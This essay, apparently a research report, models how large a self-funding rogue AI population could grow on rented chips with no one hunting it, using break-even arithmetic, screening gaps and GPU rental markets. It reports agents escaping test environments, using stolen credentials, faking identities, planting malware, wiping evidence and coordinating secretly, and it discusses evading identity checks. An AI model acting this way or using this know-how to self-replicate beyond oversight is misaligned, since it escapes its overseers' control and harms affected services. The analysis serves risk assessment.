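# Physical and market limits on the growth of a rogue AI that nobody hunts

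## What limits remain if nobody hunts a rogue AI?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation and gets its own resources, such as money, computers and accounts. Most writing on the subject asks whether such a system could escape from its developer, and whether anyone could then catch it. This section assumes that the system has already escaped, earns money, rents computers and copies itself, and that nobody comes after it. It asks whether the system would keep growing until it held a noticeable share of the world's computing power, or whether something else would stop it. Even a business that no one prosecutes can go broke, and successful ones usually level off.

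The definition leaves out motive because motive makes no difference to growth. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who objects to the phrase "going rogue" because the agents in one incident were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That may be fair to the incident, but an agent that escaped from a laboratory has to pay the same rent as one whose owner launched it and then lost interest. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human involvement. Someone might release one for profit or as an open-ended experiment, and it could keep running after that person walked away.

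### The growth loop

A copy is one running instance of the AI, together with the chips it needs. Each copy goes through the same four steps.

1. It earns. It sells freelance work or articles, trades on a market, or defrauds people.
2. It pays its own costs. Qu and colleagues count the computation that runs the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts.
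3. It saves whatever is left over.
4. It adds a copy. Once the savings cover the price of starting another machine, the AI rents one, sends over its program and settings, and starts a new instance, which goes back to step 1.

The new copy can also earn money and copy itself, so growth compounds. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, reduces this process to whether the AI can continuously earn the hourly cost of a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), for example a dollar an hour. An AI that earns exactly its costs is at break-even and doesn't grow. The post predicts roughly exponential growth for an AI that earns more.

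To take some invented figures, suppose a copy needs one GPU at $24 a day, earns $30 a day, and must put down $60 to start another copy. It saves the $60 in ten days, so the population doubles every ten days, reaching about a thousand copies after 100 days and a million after 200. These figures are optimistic for the AI, since a strong model needs at least one whole server of chips. Any steady surplus per copy would still give the same curve over a longer period, but that growth can't continue forever. The post predicts that the number of AIs will plateau. It doesn't estimate the level and treats it as a minor matter, because an AI that merely persisted would already resemble an endemic virus. But the level of the plateau determines how much money and computing power a rogue AI could hold.

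(A rogue AI could also steal computing power. That removes the rent, but it puts the copy on a machine whose owner may wipe it for quite ordinary reasons.)

### What "nobody hunts it" rules out

The scenario assumes no interdiction, meaning that nobody finds the rogue AI and takes away its machines, accounts or money. Police open no case, the developer does not look for its stolen weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), cloud companies do not search their servers for the AI, and governments pass no laws aimed at it. The rest of the economy works as usual. Cloud companies and banks still screen their customers, chip rental prices rise with demand, and rivals undercut each other.

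Assuming that nobody hunts a rogue AI helps show how much limiting its growth depends on hunting it. If it would stall by itself at a few hundred copies, then catching it is desirable but not urgent. If it would not stall, limiting its growth depends entirely on catching it. The assumption may also be more realistic than it sounds, because nobody would hunt a rogue AI that had gone unnoticed. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

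According to Qu and colleagues, a family of AI copies persists when new copies come online faster than others go down. If nobody hunts the AI, most takedowns don't happen, and a lack of money becomes the main thing that can stop the family from growing.

Most limits, but not all, remain if nobody hunts a rogue AI, because routine screening continues. Suppliers run these checks on every customer, whether or not anyone suspects a rogue AI. The main kind is know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the identity checks that banks, exchanges and some cloud companies make before they serve someone. A check counts as routine if it would happen in the same way had nobody ever heard of rogue AI. A bank's request for a passport therefore counts, but an investigator's work to link forty accounts to one hidden operator and close them all does not. Automatic fraud rules, which freeze an account after a run of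 complaints, are a less clear case. They count as screening because they run on every account, even though each freeze affects one customer.

Screening also has gaps, because anyone can create a cryptocurrency account and move funds without registration or identification, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites American guidance from 2013 that classes exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary holders.

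The scenario keeps screening, such as identity checks, because it works on an AI nobody has noticed. Removing it would mean imagining different banks, which is a much bigger change than imagining that nobody is looking. Some would define hunting more broadly. Qu and colleagues group "platform interventions" with shutdowns, so they count a closed account as a takedown, whatever prompted it. One could go further and reasonably argue that identity laws exist to catch criminals, which would make a passport check part of a continuous hunt. A reader who prefers the broader definition can leave out identity checks and consider how much the other limits would constrain the AI.

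### Four limits and four ways they can act

The first limit is chips. A rogue AI can rent only the computing power that is available to new customers now, called rentable compute. This excludes chips that owners keep for themselves or have promised under long contracts. Rentable compute is usually measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. As the AI bids for more chips, it pushes up the rent it pays.

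Identity checks may shut the AI out of an account, or limit how much it can hire or move without documents.

Limited demand causes saturation, a fall in earnings per copy as the AI runs more copies of itself. One copy that sells logo designs may do well, but the ten-thousandth is selling to people who already have a logo. Fraud also earns less per copy once the easy victims have lost their money or grown wary.

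Competition from legitimate AI companies also cuts a rogue AI's income. These companies sell much the same work and often own their chips. If they accept a small markup over their costs, the market price may fall below what a copy of the rogue AI running on rented chips needs to charge.

Any of these could act on growth in one of four ways, and the difference matters more than the label on the limit.

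- An entry barrier prevents growth from starting. A would-be taxi driver who cannot get a licence earns no fares at all, but once past the licensing office has no more trouble from it.
- A fixed ceiling stops growth at a set size. A theatre with 500 seats sells 500 tickets a night, however good the play.
- A rising ceiling stops growth at a size that itself increases. A school cannot enrol more children than the town has, but a growing town has more of them each year.
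- A delay only makes growth slower. Roadworks cost a driver an hour, and the driver still arrives.

For a while, a rising ceiling and a delay look alike because the population grows slowly in both cases. Under a rising ceiling, the AI grows only as fast as chip production or its customers' budgets, so its share of the total stays constant. With a delay, it keeps compounding at its own rate and its share rises. If the doubling time in the invented example increases from ten days to forty, the only change is that the AI reaches a thousand copies after 400 days instead of 100.

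The same limit can affect AIs differently. An identity check may keep out an AI that cannot produce a passport but only delay one that can pay people to open accounts for it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) finds that collaboration creates a population threshold for takeoff. Similarly, animals that depend on company to feed or breed need a group of a certain size to thrive, and smaller groups dwindle. If the paper is right, a handful of copies might fail in a market where a few hundred would prosper, and an estimate based on what one copy can earn could be too high or too low.

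### How things stand in late 2026

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (post, 9 October 2026), Sourbut distinguishes four things that headlines conflate. An AI can break into someone else's system without permission, break out of the environment its operators meant to confine it to, escape fully, or infiltrate an organisation as an insider. For the growth loop, full escape means running on machines outside the developer's reach. Sourbut judges that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, and that full escape and infiltration remain hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

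A case in July made this a public matter. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, report that OpenAI had set models to practise advanced hacking in a test environment it described as "highly isolated", with weakened guardrails. An agent got onto the internet, and the models used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, apparently to get information that would help with the task. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 found one another on a secret message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. When the agent that created the board ran low on its computing budget, it handed its work to a better-resourced successor.

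That handover slightly resembles the last step of the growth loop. But OpenAI was running both agents, so the episode did not test whether an agent could earn enough to cover its own costs.

*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes two later disclosures, both from one day in August. In one, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model faked identities to plant malware while being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute. Fortune adds that they attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. In the other, an agent broke into a real website. Agents have therefore already set up fake profiles on real services, which bears on how well identity checks would limit a rogue AI.

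No full escape had been publicly reported by early December 2026, but that is only modest evidence that none had happened. One reason is Verma's point about weak detection. Another is that the public record is incomplete. Platformer notes that agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July, and that what happened afterwards is not publicly known because it fell outside the scope of the investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

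There is also little evidence that an AI could support itself over long periods, as Qu and colleagues found in April. One agent they cite published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, just enough to cover a single GPU at a dollar an hour ($168). They also cite the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects. In results from 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Even a much higher score would not show that agents can support themselves, because the index measures whether the work was good enough, and an agent can lose money on good work. Qu and colleagues complain that hardly any benchmark counts revenue and running costs together.

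Because there is no rogue AI to observe, estimates of its limits have to start with economic records of chip rental prices, customer spending and rivals' profit margins. Simulations help with predicting behaviour. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which agents needed energy to keep operating and had limited resources. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced things of value, traded, and negotiated over access to opportunities. This suggests that an AI would not need a special commercial drive to enter the loop at step 1. It is little evidence of what human customers would pay, since the agents traded in an environment built for the experiments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether agents will and can copy themselves, the last step, in a simulation where an automated process keeps shutting services down to reclaim resources.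 It does not test whether they could afford to.

Analogies are an even looser guide. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) discusses the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a Cornell student released on 2 November 1988. Within a day it had reached some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, and many of them crashed under the load. The worm shows how fast a program can copy itself when machines cost it nothing. But it took over computers instead of renting them, had nothing to sell and faced no competitor, so it could have met only one of the four limits, the supply of machines. Small firms and criminal gangs are better comparisons for the other three, because they have to find customers and pay suppliers.

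## How large can a population grow when each copy must pay its own rent?

An AI on rented machines must pay for them by the hour, so its size depends on how many its earnings can cover. Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels by how independent they are of people. Starting at level 2, an agent must pay its own rent.

1. A tool-assisted agent browses the web, writes code and uses online services, but a sponsor supplies its accounts and computers. It stops when the sponsor stops it.
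2. An economically self-sustained agent holds its own money and earns at least what it costs to run. It still sits on one host or behind one account, so whoever closes that account stops it, however much money it has.
3. A replication-persistent agent can start again on a fresh machine. What lasts is the family of copies, and the loss of any one copy matters little.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent also revises its own methods and code as platforms change their rules and old ways of making money dry up.

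A rogue AI must copy itself to grow, as agents do from level 3 up. The levels are meant to be cumulative, so an agent that copies itself should already have earned enough to cover its costs. But an agent could copy itself while living on savings or stolen money, and its population might look healthy for a few months.

### The break-even condition

To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue has to cover its running costs over the same period, such as a day or a week. The cost of failed attempts is the easiest to underestimate. If every attempt costs the same and one in four succeeds, the agent pays for an average of four attempts per sale. Qu and colleagues add that agent software can use enormous amounts of text, which providers bill by the word fragment, but that the price of running a model is falling quickly. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports that its M2.5 model can run for about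 a dollar an hour.

Level 3 also requires new copies to start faster than existing ones shut down. If nobody takes copies down, even one new copy a year is enough, so meeting this condition depends on whether the copies earn enough to cover their rent.

A copy of a rogue AI can disappear without police or a cloud company shutting it down, for example because it can't pay for its server. *Ecology of AI Agents*, which models an AI population as additions minus losses, counts exhausted budgets and expired credentials as losses, along with detection and shutdown. Exhausted budgets and expired credentials are mostly failures to break even, so growth still depends on whether copies earn enough to cover their costs.

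The equations in that paper can't give a maximum size because they assume that each member of the population can keep adding new members without running short of computers or accounts. Crawley and Tanaka, who wrote it, state this assumption and note that scarcity would make the rate of additions depend on the size of the population. Without scarcity, a population that is large enough to grow at all grows forever. For there to be a maximum size, something has to get worse as copies multiply, and the obvious candidate is what each copy earns.

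### Sustainable size

Suppose a rogue AI runs 1,000 chips, and each earns $10 an hour by selling some kind of work. Those figures are invented, but the rent of $2.74 an hour is the mid-October price for an H100 in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If we leave out all other costs for now, each chip clears $7.26 an hour, which the AI spends on more chips.

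More chips produce more work, and to sell it the AI has to cut its price or take on customers who value the work less. How far the price must fall depends on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the amount sold, so customers spend the same total whatever the price. With an elasticity of 2, halving the price quadruples the amount sold. Read the other way round, the AI can run twice as many chips at half the earnings each in the first case, and four times as many in the second. In general,

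*earnings per chip-hour = $10 × (1,000 ÷ number of chips)^(1 ÷ elasticity)*

Growth out of earnings stops when this falls to $2.74. The number of chips at that point is the sustainable size:

*sustainable size = 1,000 × (10 ÷ 2.74)^elasticity*

| Chips | Earnings per chip-hour, elasticity 1 | Earnings per chip-hour, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 2,000 | $5.00 | $7.07 |
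| 3,650 | $2.74 | $5.23 |
| 8,000 | $1.25 | $3.54 |
| 13,320 | $0.75 | $2.74 |

So the population stops growing at about 3,650 chips if the elasticity is 1 and at about 13,300 if it is 2. If each copy needs an eight-chip server, that is roughly 460 or 1,700 copies. An elasticity of 1 is a reasonable starting point, since *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary short-run estimate of just above one for AI models, though the elasticity of demand for logos or fraud could be quite different. The larger figure is less reliable than the smaller one because it assumes a constant elasticity over a thirteenfold expansion, and real elasticities change along the demand curve.

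At the sustainable size, the AI spends all its income on rent, so its income divided by the annual rent for one chip gives the number of chips it can run, whatever the elasticity. An H100 at $2.74 an hour costs about $24,000 a year to rent continuously, so a rogue AI can run about 42 of them on an income of $1 million a year, or about 42,000 on $1 billion. The 3,650 chips in the example correspond to a market worth $87.6 million a year.

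Qu and colleagues dispute the claim that an agent will never earn enough to support itself. They argue that it's enough to be profitable in a narrow line of work, or now and then, so economic difficulty may delay self-funding agents without ruling them out. Their argument that such agents could exist seems right, but a narrow line of work is also a small market. By the shortcut, an agent that captured a whole niche worth a million dollars a year would end up with about five servers.

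### Chips or cash

A population at its sustainable size holds as many chips as it can pay for and saves nothing. An AI trying to accumulate money would stop growing much earlier.

With an elasticity of 2, the hourly surplus is $7,260 at 1,000 chips. It peaks at about $9,120 with about 3,330 chips, a quarter of the sustainable size, and then falls to zero at the sustainable size because each added chip lowers the price that all the others earn. With an elasticity of 1, the AI would do better not to expand at all, since total takings stay at $10,000 an hour while every extra chip adds to the rent.

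Whether a rogue AI would show this restraint depends partly on who holds the money. Qu and colleagues describe several arrangements. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns, a copy deciding whether to start another considers its own surplus but not the small loss the newcomer causes all the others. Fishing boats deplete shared waters for the same reason. Such a population should grow until its copies only break even. Copies that share one wallet could in principle notice when expansion no longer raises their total surplus and stop.

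In another arrangement, each copy pays part of its surplus to the original developer. This slows growth but doesn't change the sustainable population size, because copies that only break even have no surplus to share.

Start-up costs also slow growth. Suppose that adding a chip costs a one-off $1,973, equal to a month's rent. With an elasticity of 1, the population at first adds between three and four chips an hour, but fewer than one an hour by the time it has 3,000. It reaches about 2,330 chips after three weeks and 3,490 after twelve, then slowly approaches 3,650. Doubling the start-up cost would double the time taken to reach each size without changing the final size. Of the four ways a limit can act, start-up costs act as a delay and falling earnings as a ceiling.

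### What moves the ceiling

Suppose the AI earns twice as much per chip at every size, perhaps because it has found better-paid work, so that 1,000 chips earn $20 an hour each. With an elasticity of 1, the ceiling doubles to about 7,300 chips. With an elasticity of 2, it quadruples to about 53,300, because the AI must run four times as many chips to push the doubled price back down to the break-even level. If earnings per chip keep improving, elastic demand matters far more than the first example suggests.

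Other kinds of doubling have different effects.

| Change | Sustainable size, elasticity 1 | Sustainable size, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,650 | 13,320 |
| Each chip earns twice as much at every size | 7,300 | 53,280 |
| Twice as many customers | 7,300 | 26,640 |
| Each chip does twice as much work | 3,650 | 26,640 |
| Rent of $3.53 an hour instead of $2.74 | 2,830 | 8,030 |

In the fourth row, the AI does twice as much work per chip, but the number of chips it can sustain stays at 3,650. The AI has to find buyers for the extra work, and with an elasticity of 1, doubling output halves the price, so each chip earns what it did before. Greater efficiency raises the limit on chips only if demand is elastic enough that customers spend more in total when the price falls.

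The median price that cloud companies advertised in the same week of October was $3.53, according to EconoTimes. A rogue AI that paid this price would lose more than a fifth of its sustainable size with an elasticity of 1 and about 40% with an elasticity of 2. The costs that the example left out, such as tools, fees and failed attempts, have the same effect as higher rent. The AI's own bidding could also raise the rent.

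All of these ceilings are fixed only while demand and rent stay constant, and a growing market would raise them.

### Going broke while breaking even

The break-even condition concerns expected revenue, but an agent has to pay rent with the cash it has, so an agent that is profitable on average can still run out of money.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) shows how a business can run out of cash while waiting for its revenue. AI models managed simulated online shops in 90 runs. Each shop paid its costs immediately, but its revenue was held in escrow for nine days and then took more time to withdraw, so no shop received cash from sales before day 15. Two shops run by GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before any of their revenue had settled. In total, 17 shops overdrew their bank accounts, and ten of those went bankrupt. Some of this was mismanagement, since on 66 of the 177 overdrawn days the shop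 already had enough money in its wallet to cover the gap. The usual remedy is a large cash buffer, which according to the paper "buys survival and caps growth".

A reserve slows the growth of a rogue AI population, but "caps" is too strong a word, because each copy sets the money aside only once, like a higher start-up cost. The reserve lowers the sustainable size only if copies keep failing in spite of it. Suppose that a tenth of the copies fail each month through bad luck and that replacing each one costs a month's rent. The survivors must then earn 10% more than their rent to keep the population level. In the invented market, that cuts the sustainable size from 3,650 chips to about 3,320 with an elasticity of 1, and from 13,320 to about 11,010 with an elasticity of 2. The population can still be large, but the break-even calculation overstates its size a little.

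A very small population is more exposed, since one unlucky month can finish it.

### A simulated fleet that paid its own rent

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated a population of seedboxes, which are servers that keep files available for other people to download. Each server (a node) rents its own machine, holds its own Bitcoin and shares freely licensed videos. The nodes follow fixed rules and don't use a language model to make decisions, which makes the economics easier to see. Every twelve hours, a node checks its funds. It may extend its lease or pay for a child node, and if it has almost run out, it passes what is left to the richest node it can find.

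A node costs EUR 98 for 30 days, or EUR 3.27 a day. It starts a child only if it can still cover its own rent for roughly 90 days afterwards. The child gets 30 days of paid rent plus 40% of the Bitcoin the parent has left after paying the bill.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the node software on one workstation against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server-rental market, with each simulated day taking about 22 seconds.

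In one run the fleet received EUR 10,000 at the start and no income. It recorded 33 births, all within the first 25 simulated days, and held at about that number until the first node died on day 49. The last died on day 153. Without income the fleet had to die out, because EUR 10,000 buys only 3,061 days of server time at EUR 3.27 a day. Copying doesn't increase that total, which is enough to run one server for more than eight years or 33 servers for about three months each.

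In the model's terms, this fleet had a sustainable size of zero, yet it grew to 33 nodes in less than a month. On day 25, its growth would have looked like a takeoff. A rogue AI that came into a large sum could also temporarily outgrow its sustainable size. At $2.74 an hour, a theft of $10 million would pay for about 5,070 H100s for thirty days, well above the 3,650 chips that the invented market could support, or for about 417 of them for a year. Early growth is a poor guide to where a population will settle unless its income is known.

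In the other run, Dogariu and Pouwelse gave the nodes a simulated income. The fleet had 268 births and 190 deaths over 510 simulated days, and for most of that time between 40 and 80 nodes were live. On a graph, the population appears to have settled at its natural level.

The fleet in Dogariu and Pouwelse's experiment levelled off because of the memory of one computer, so the plateau doesn't show where a market would stop a fleet. The workstation could handle only about 60 to 80 nodes, so they switched off all income whenever the fleet reached 60 nodes and switched it back on when the number fell to 40. The fleet went up and down between those thresholds, overshooting them somewhat because nodes that already had money kept reproducing. The run ended when the workstation crashed.

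The simulation also could not have shown saturation, because its income grew in proportion to the number of nodes. Each node earned about the same on average in a fleet of 70 as in a fleet of seven. In the invented market, this would be like selling unlimited work at $10 an hour, and the sustainable size would be infinite.

The income was also far too high. Dogariu and Pouwelse set it at up to ten times the rent, partly because the replica Bitcoin network was losing about half of the payments. Even after those losses, a node would have received as much as five times its rent. They acknowledge that this is well above what sharing files could realistically earn. They conclude that such a fleet can sustain itself when its income covers the rent, which only restates the break-even condition. The run supports a narrower claim, that a population with enough income can keep replacing its members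 for 510 simulated days with nobody in charge, even when most of them fail. About 160 of the 270 nodes lived less than 80 days, and a small number of rich ones did most of the replacing.

In Dogariu and Pouwelse's study, each node inherited a caution setting, with small random changes, that fixed how much rent money it kept in reserve after paying for a child. While income was flowing, the less cautious nodes had children about 50% faster. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected the cautious nodes to make up for this by surviving pauses in income better, but those nodes died slightly more often. This is probably because the pauses were short, so the less cautious nodes soon had money again. A longer pause might well reverse the result. Still, it suggests that while income is flowing, a population of independent copies would come to consist mostly of those that expand soonest, and so would grow towards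 the sustainable size even if many copies started out cautious.

Nobody has yet shown where a real fleet of this sort would get its money. Each node has to earn EUR 3.27 a day from 400 gigabytes of storage, or about EUR 241 a month per terabyte, which is roughly ten times the commercial price. Dogariu and Pouwelse attribute the difference to renting servers one at a time at retail prices, while large providers spread the cost of their own hardware over many customers. The remaining customers are people whose files other services refuse to host, and Dogariu and Pouwelse do not settle how to get even them to pay.

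## How much computing power is there to rent or buy?

In the invented market, the rogue AI paid the same $2.74 an hour for every chip. That assumption is reasonable for a few thousand chips but would be badly wrong for a few hundred thousand, because only a small part of the world's AI chips is for hire on any given day.

### The world's stock

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, counts chips in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The count covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The conversion doesn't account for memory, which often determines whether a chip can run a given model.

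By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because data centres take weeks or months to install what they receive. About 16 million were in operation if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the 2025 figure implies about 52 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, with roughly 32 to 41 million of them running. This is an extrapolation from uncertain estimates, but 35 million running is a good enough round number for what follows.

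Ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

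| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

That adds up to about 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of the chips then running. So at least half of the world's AI computing power was probably doing something else, but that half can't be counted as available. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, large technology companies rent their chips to customers, use them in their own AI labs, and run products such as search and ad selection on them. Meta has no cloud business. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud division, which uses some of it to run Google's own models for business customers.

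### The part a newcomer can hire

Even among the chips that cloud companies do rent out, most are already under contract. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents mainly on long-term contracts, so it keeps the same chips for years. Google has a similar arrangement with SpaceX, which absorbed the AI company xAI and its data centres. It pays SpaceX $920 million a month under an agreement that lasts until June 2029, according to *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

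Epoch AI's datasets record who buys chips, who owns them and how much the largest labs use. Nobody has measured how many chips a stranger could rent by the hour, and Epoch AI cannot rank the three uses above by size. Any figure for rentable compute is therefore a guess, but an episode in November 2026 gives some idea of the scale.

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis told its clients in a note that Anthropic might not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s (a later version of the H100 with more memory), and that SpaceX was already offering the cluster to other tenants from early 2027. All the press accounts rely on that note. IT之家 adds that an Anthropic executive had told analysts earlier in the month that the company's agreement with SpaceX would not run past the middle of 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says Anthropic told him it would very likely keep renting and wanted much more,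 but he has an obvious interest in saying so. If SpaceX is already offering the cluster for next year, it presumably expects it to be available.

Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, compares SpaceX's asking price of about $5 per chip-hour with a going rate of $6.53, a discount of 23%. Suppose the whole discount was needed to find tenants for 50,000 extra chips. If customers' elasticity of demand for chips is 1, about 160,000 H200s were already on the market, and if it is 0.5, there were about 350,000. Some of the discount surely has other causes, such as the size of the block and the new chips due in 2027, which would make the existing pool larger. Epoch AI uses a figure of about 2 million for all H200s ever made.

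H200s are only one type of chip, so half a million H100-equivalents for rent across all types, or about 1.4% of the running stock, looks like a low guess. The true figure could easily be two or three times as large, and I would not be astonished if it were ten times as large.

### How a large tenant raises its own rent

A new customer can still rent chips during a shortage. The number for rent is more or less fixed in any given week, so extra demand raises rents until some other customers decide their work isn't worth the new price. The newcomer and the remaining customers then all pay more.

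How much more depends on the other tenants. If they give up chips readily, a small rise is enough. With the pool fixed,

*new rent = $2.74 × (pool ÷ chips left for the others)^(1 ÷ elasticity)*

where the elasticity is that of the other tenants' demand. The estimate of just above one mentioned earlier was for AI models, and demand for the chips underneath could be less elastic in the short run, so the table also gives the results for 0.5. The pool is the guess of 500,000.

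| Chips the AI rents | Share of the pool | Rent, elasticity 1 | Rent, elasticity 0.5 | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 0.8% | $2.76 | $2.79 | about $0.1 billion |
| 50,000 | 10% | $3.04 | $3.38 | $1.3–1.5 billion |
| 250,000 | 50% | $5.48 | $10.96 | $12–24 billion |

When the AI rents 4,200 chips, it raises the rental price by a few cents, well within a normal week's movement. At 250,000 chips, it pays two to four times the old rent on every chip it holds, including the ones it rented first.

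The same effect lowers the sustainable size, but only slightly for a small population. In the invented market with an elasticity of 1, the sustainable size falls from 3,650 chips to about 3,620. If customers' budgets were a hundred times larger, it would fall from 365,000 to about 211,000, because the AI would be renting over 40% of the pool.

These rents are probably too high, since the pool is not fixed. When rents go up, a company with a long lease and idle machines has a reason to sublet them. Some already do, according to brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, published in December. Cloud companies can also move chips from their own projects to paying customers. Over a year or more, manufacturers add new chips.

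### Rents in 2026

The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% between January and May, and according to Epoch AI the most likely cause is demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. In one deal, Anthropic agreed to rent about 300,000 H100-equivalents plus part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year.

Rents for older chips rose along with those for new ones. H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to late November, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), an article in a Chinese-language American newspaper, even as Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value from their October high. The article mentions tighter credit as a possible reason, which would make sense if companies that could no longer borrow to buy new chips kept renting old ones.

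The two October prices for an H100 came from different kinds of data. The $2.74 index tracks completed rentals from neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) and gives more weight to large deals. The $3.53 figure is the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers. EconoTimes warns against comparing them directly. A newcomer renting two servers for a week would probably pay closer to the advertised price, and one renting hundreds might get near the index.

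The choice of price changes how many chips a given income can rent:

| Rent per H100-hour | Basis | One chip for a year | Chips for $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| about $1.80 | late 2025, worked back from the 60% rise | $15,800 | 6,300 |
| $2.74 | completed rentals, mid-October 2026 | $24,000 | 4,200 |
| $2.95 | implied price, 28 November 2026 | $25,800 | 3,900 |
| $3.53 | advertised rates, mid-October 2026 | $30,900 | 3,200 |

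An AI with a steady income of $100 million would have lost more than a third of its chips in a year, even if it made no mistakes. That income is small for this market. Once SpaceX has delivered everything it has promised, Anthropic will owe it $3.1 billion a month, or about $100 million a day.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from 30 November, then reported a sudden oversupply of the newest chips. *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, says that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% within weeks. Rents fell partly because an American export order left more chips in the domestic market, and partly because more expensive financing and delays in building data centres reduced AI companies' demand. SpaceX cut its price for small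 clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's current generation, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for large training clusters were still rising.

It is less clear that this helps someone who rents by the hour. Ornn, a GPU rental platform, recorded a fall of 8.8% in the on-demand price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, between 8 and 24 November, much less than the fall in long contracts. By the following weekend, a different measure had the B200 up 4.7% on the week, at $9.52, and the H100 up 2.1%, at $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). So the glut, as of early December, is mostly in new chips on long leases. A rogue AI would find those hard to use, because a three-year lease suits a tenant with a credit record and some confidence about where it will be when the lease ends.

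Before the cut, SpaceX charged small tenants considerably more per chip than it charged customers such as Anthropic and Google. Parekh calls the difference a scarcity premium and reports that it has gone.

### The smallest workable purchase

A rogue AI cannot start with one chip unless it is a small model, because a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes, which is too little. Two servers have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 for the text the model is working on.

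Running one copy on sixteen H100s, or two servers, at $2.74 per GPU-hour costs about $44 an hour, $1,050 a day or $384,000 a year. The copy has to earn this to cover its rent, but it can work on many jobs at once and so earn it from several customers combined. The blogging agent described earlier took in about $200 in its best-known week. A week's rent is about $7,400 for the two servers and $460 for a single H100.

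Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves the weights to about 500 gigabytes, so the model fits on one server at about $22 an hour, with some loss of quality. Newer chips with more memory reduce the number of servers but not necessarily the price. Eight H200s can barely hold the trillion-parameter model, and at late-November prices they cost $55 an hour ($6.88 each), while sixteen H100s cost $47 ($2.95 each). On paper, the H200 performs the same number of operations per second as the H100, so tenants are paying more than twice as much per chip largely for memory, which a count in H100-equivalents does not measure.

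The earlier conversion of the sustainable size into copies was based on one server per copy. With two servers per copy, the 3,650 chips in the invented market can run about 230 copies instead of 460.

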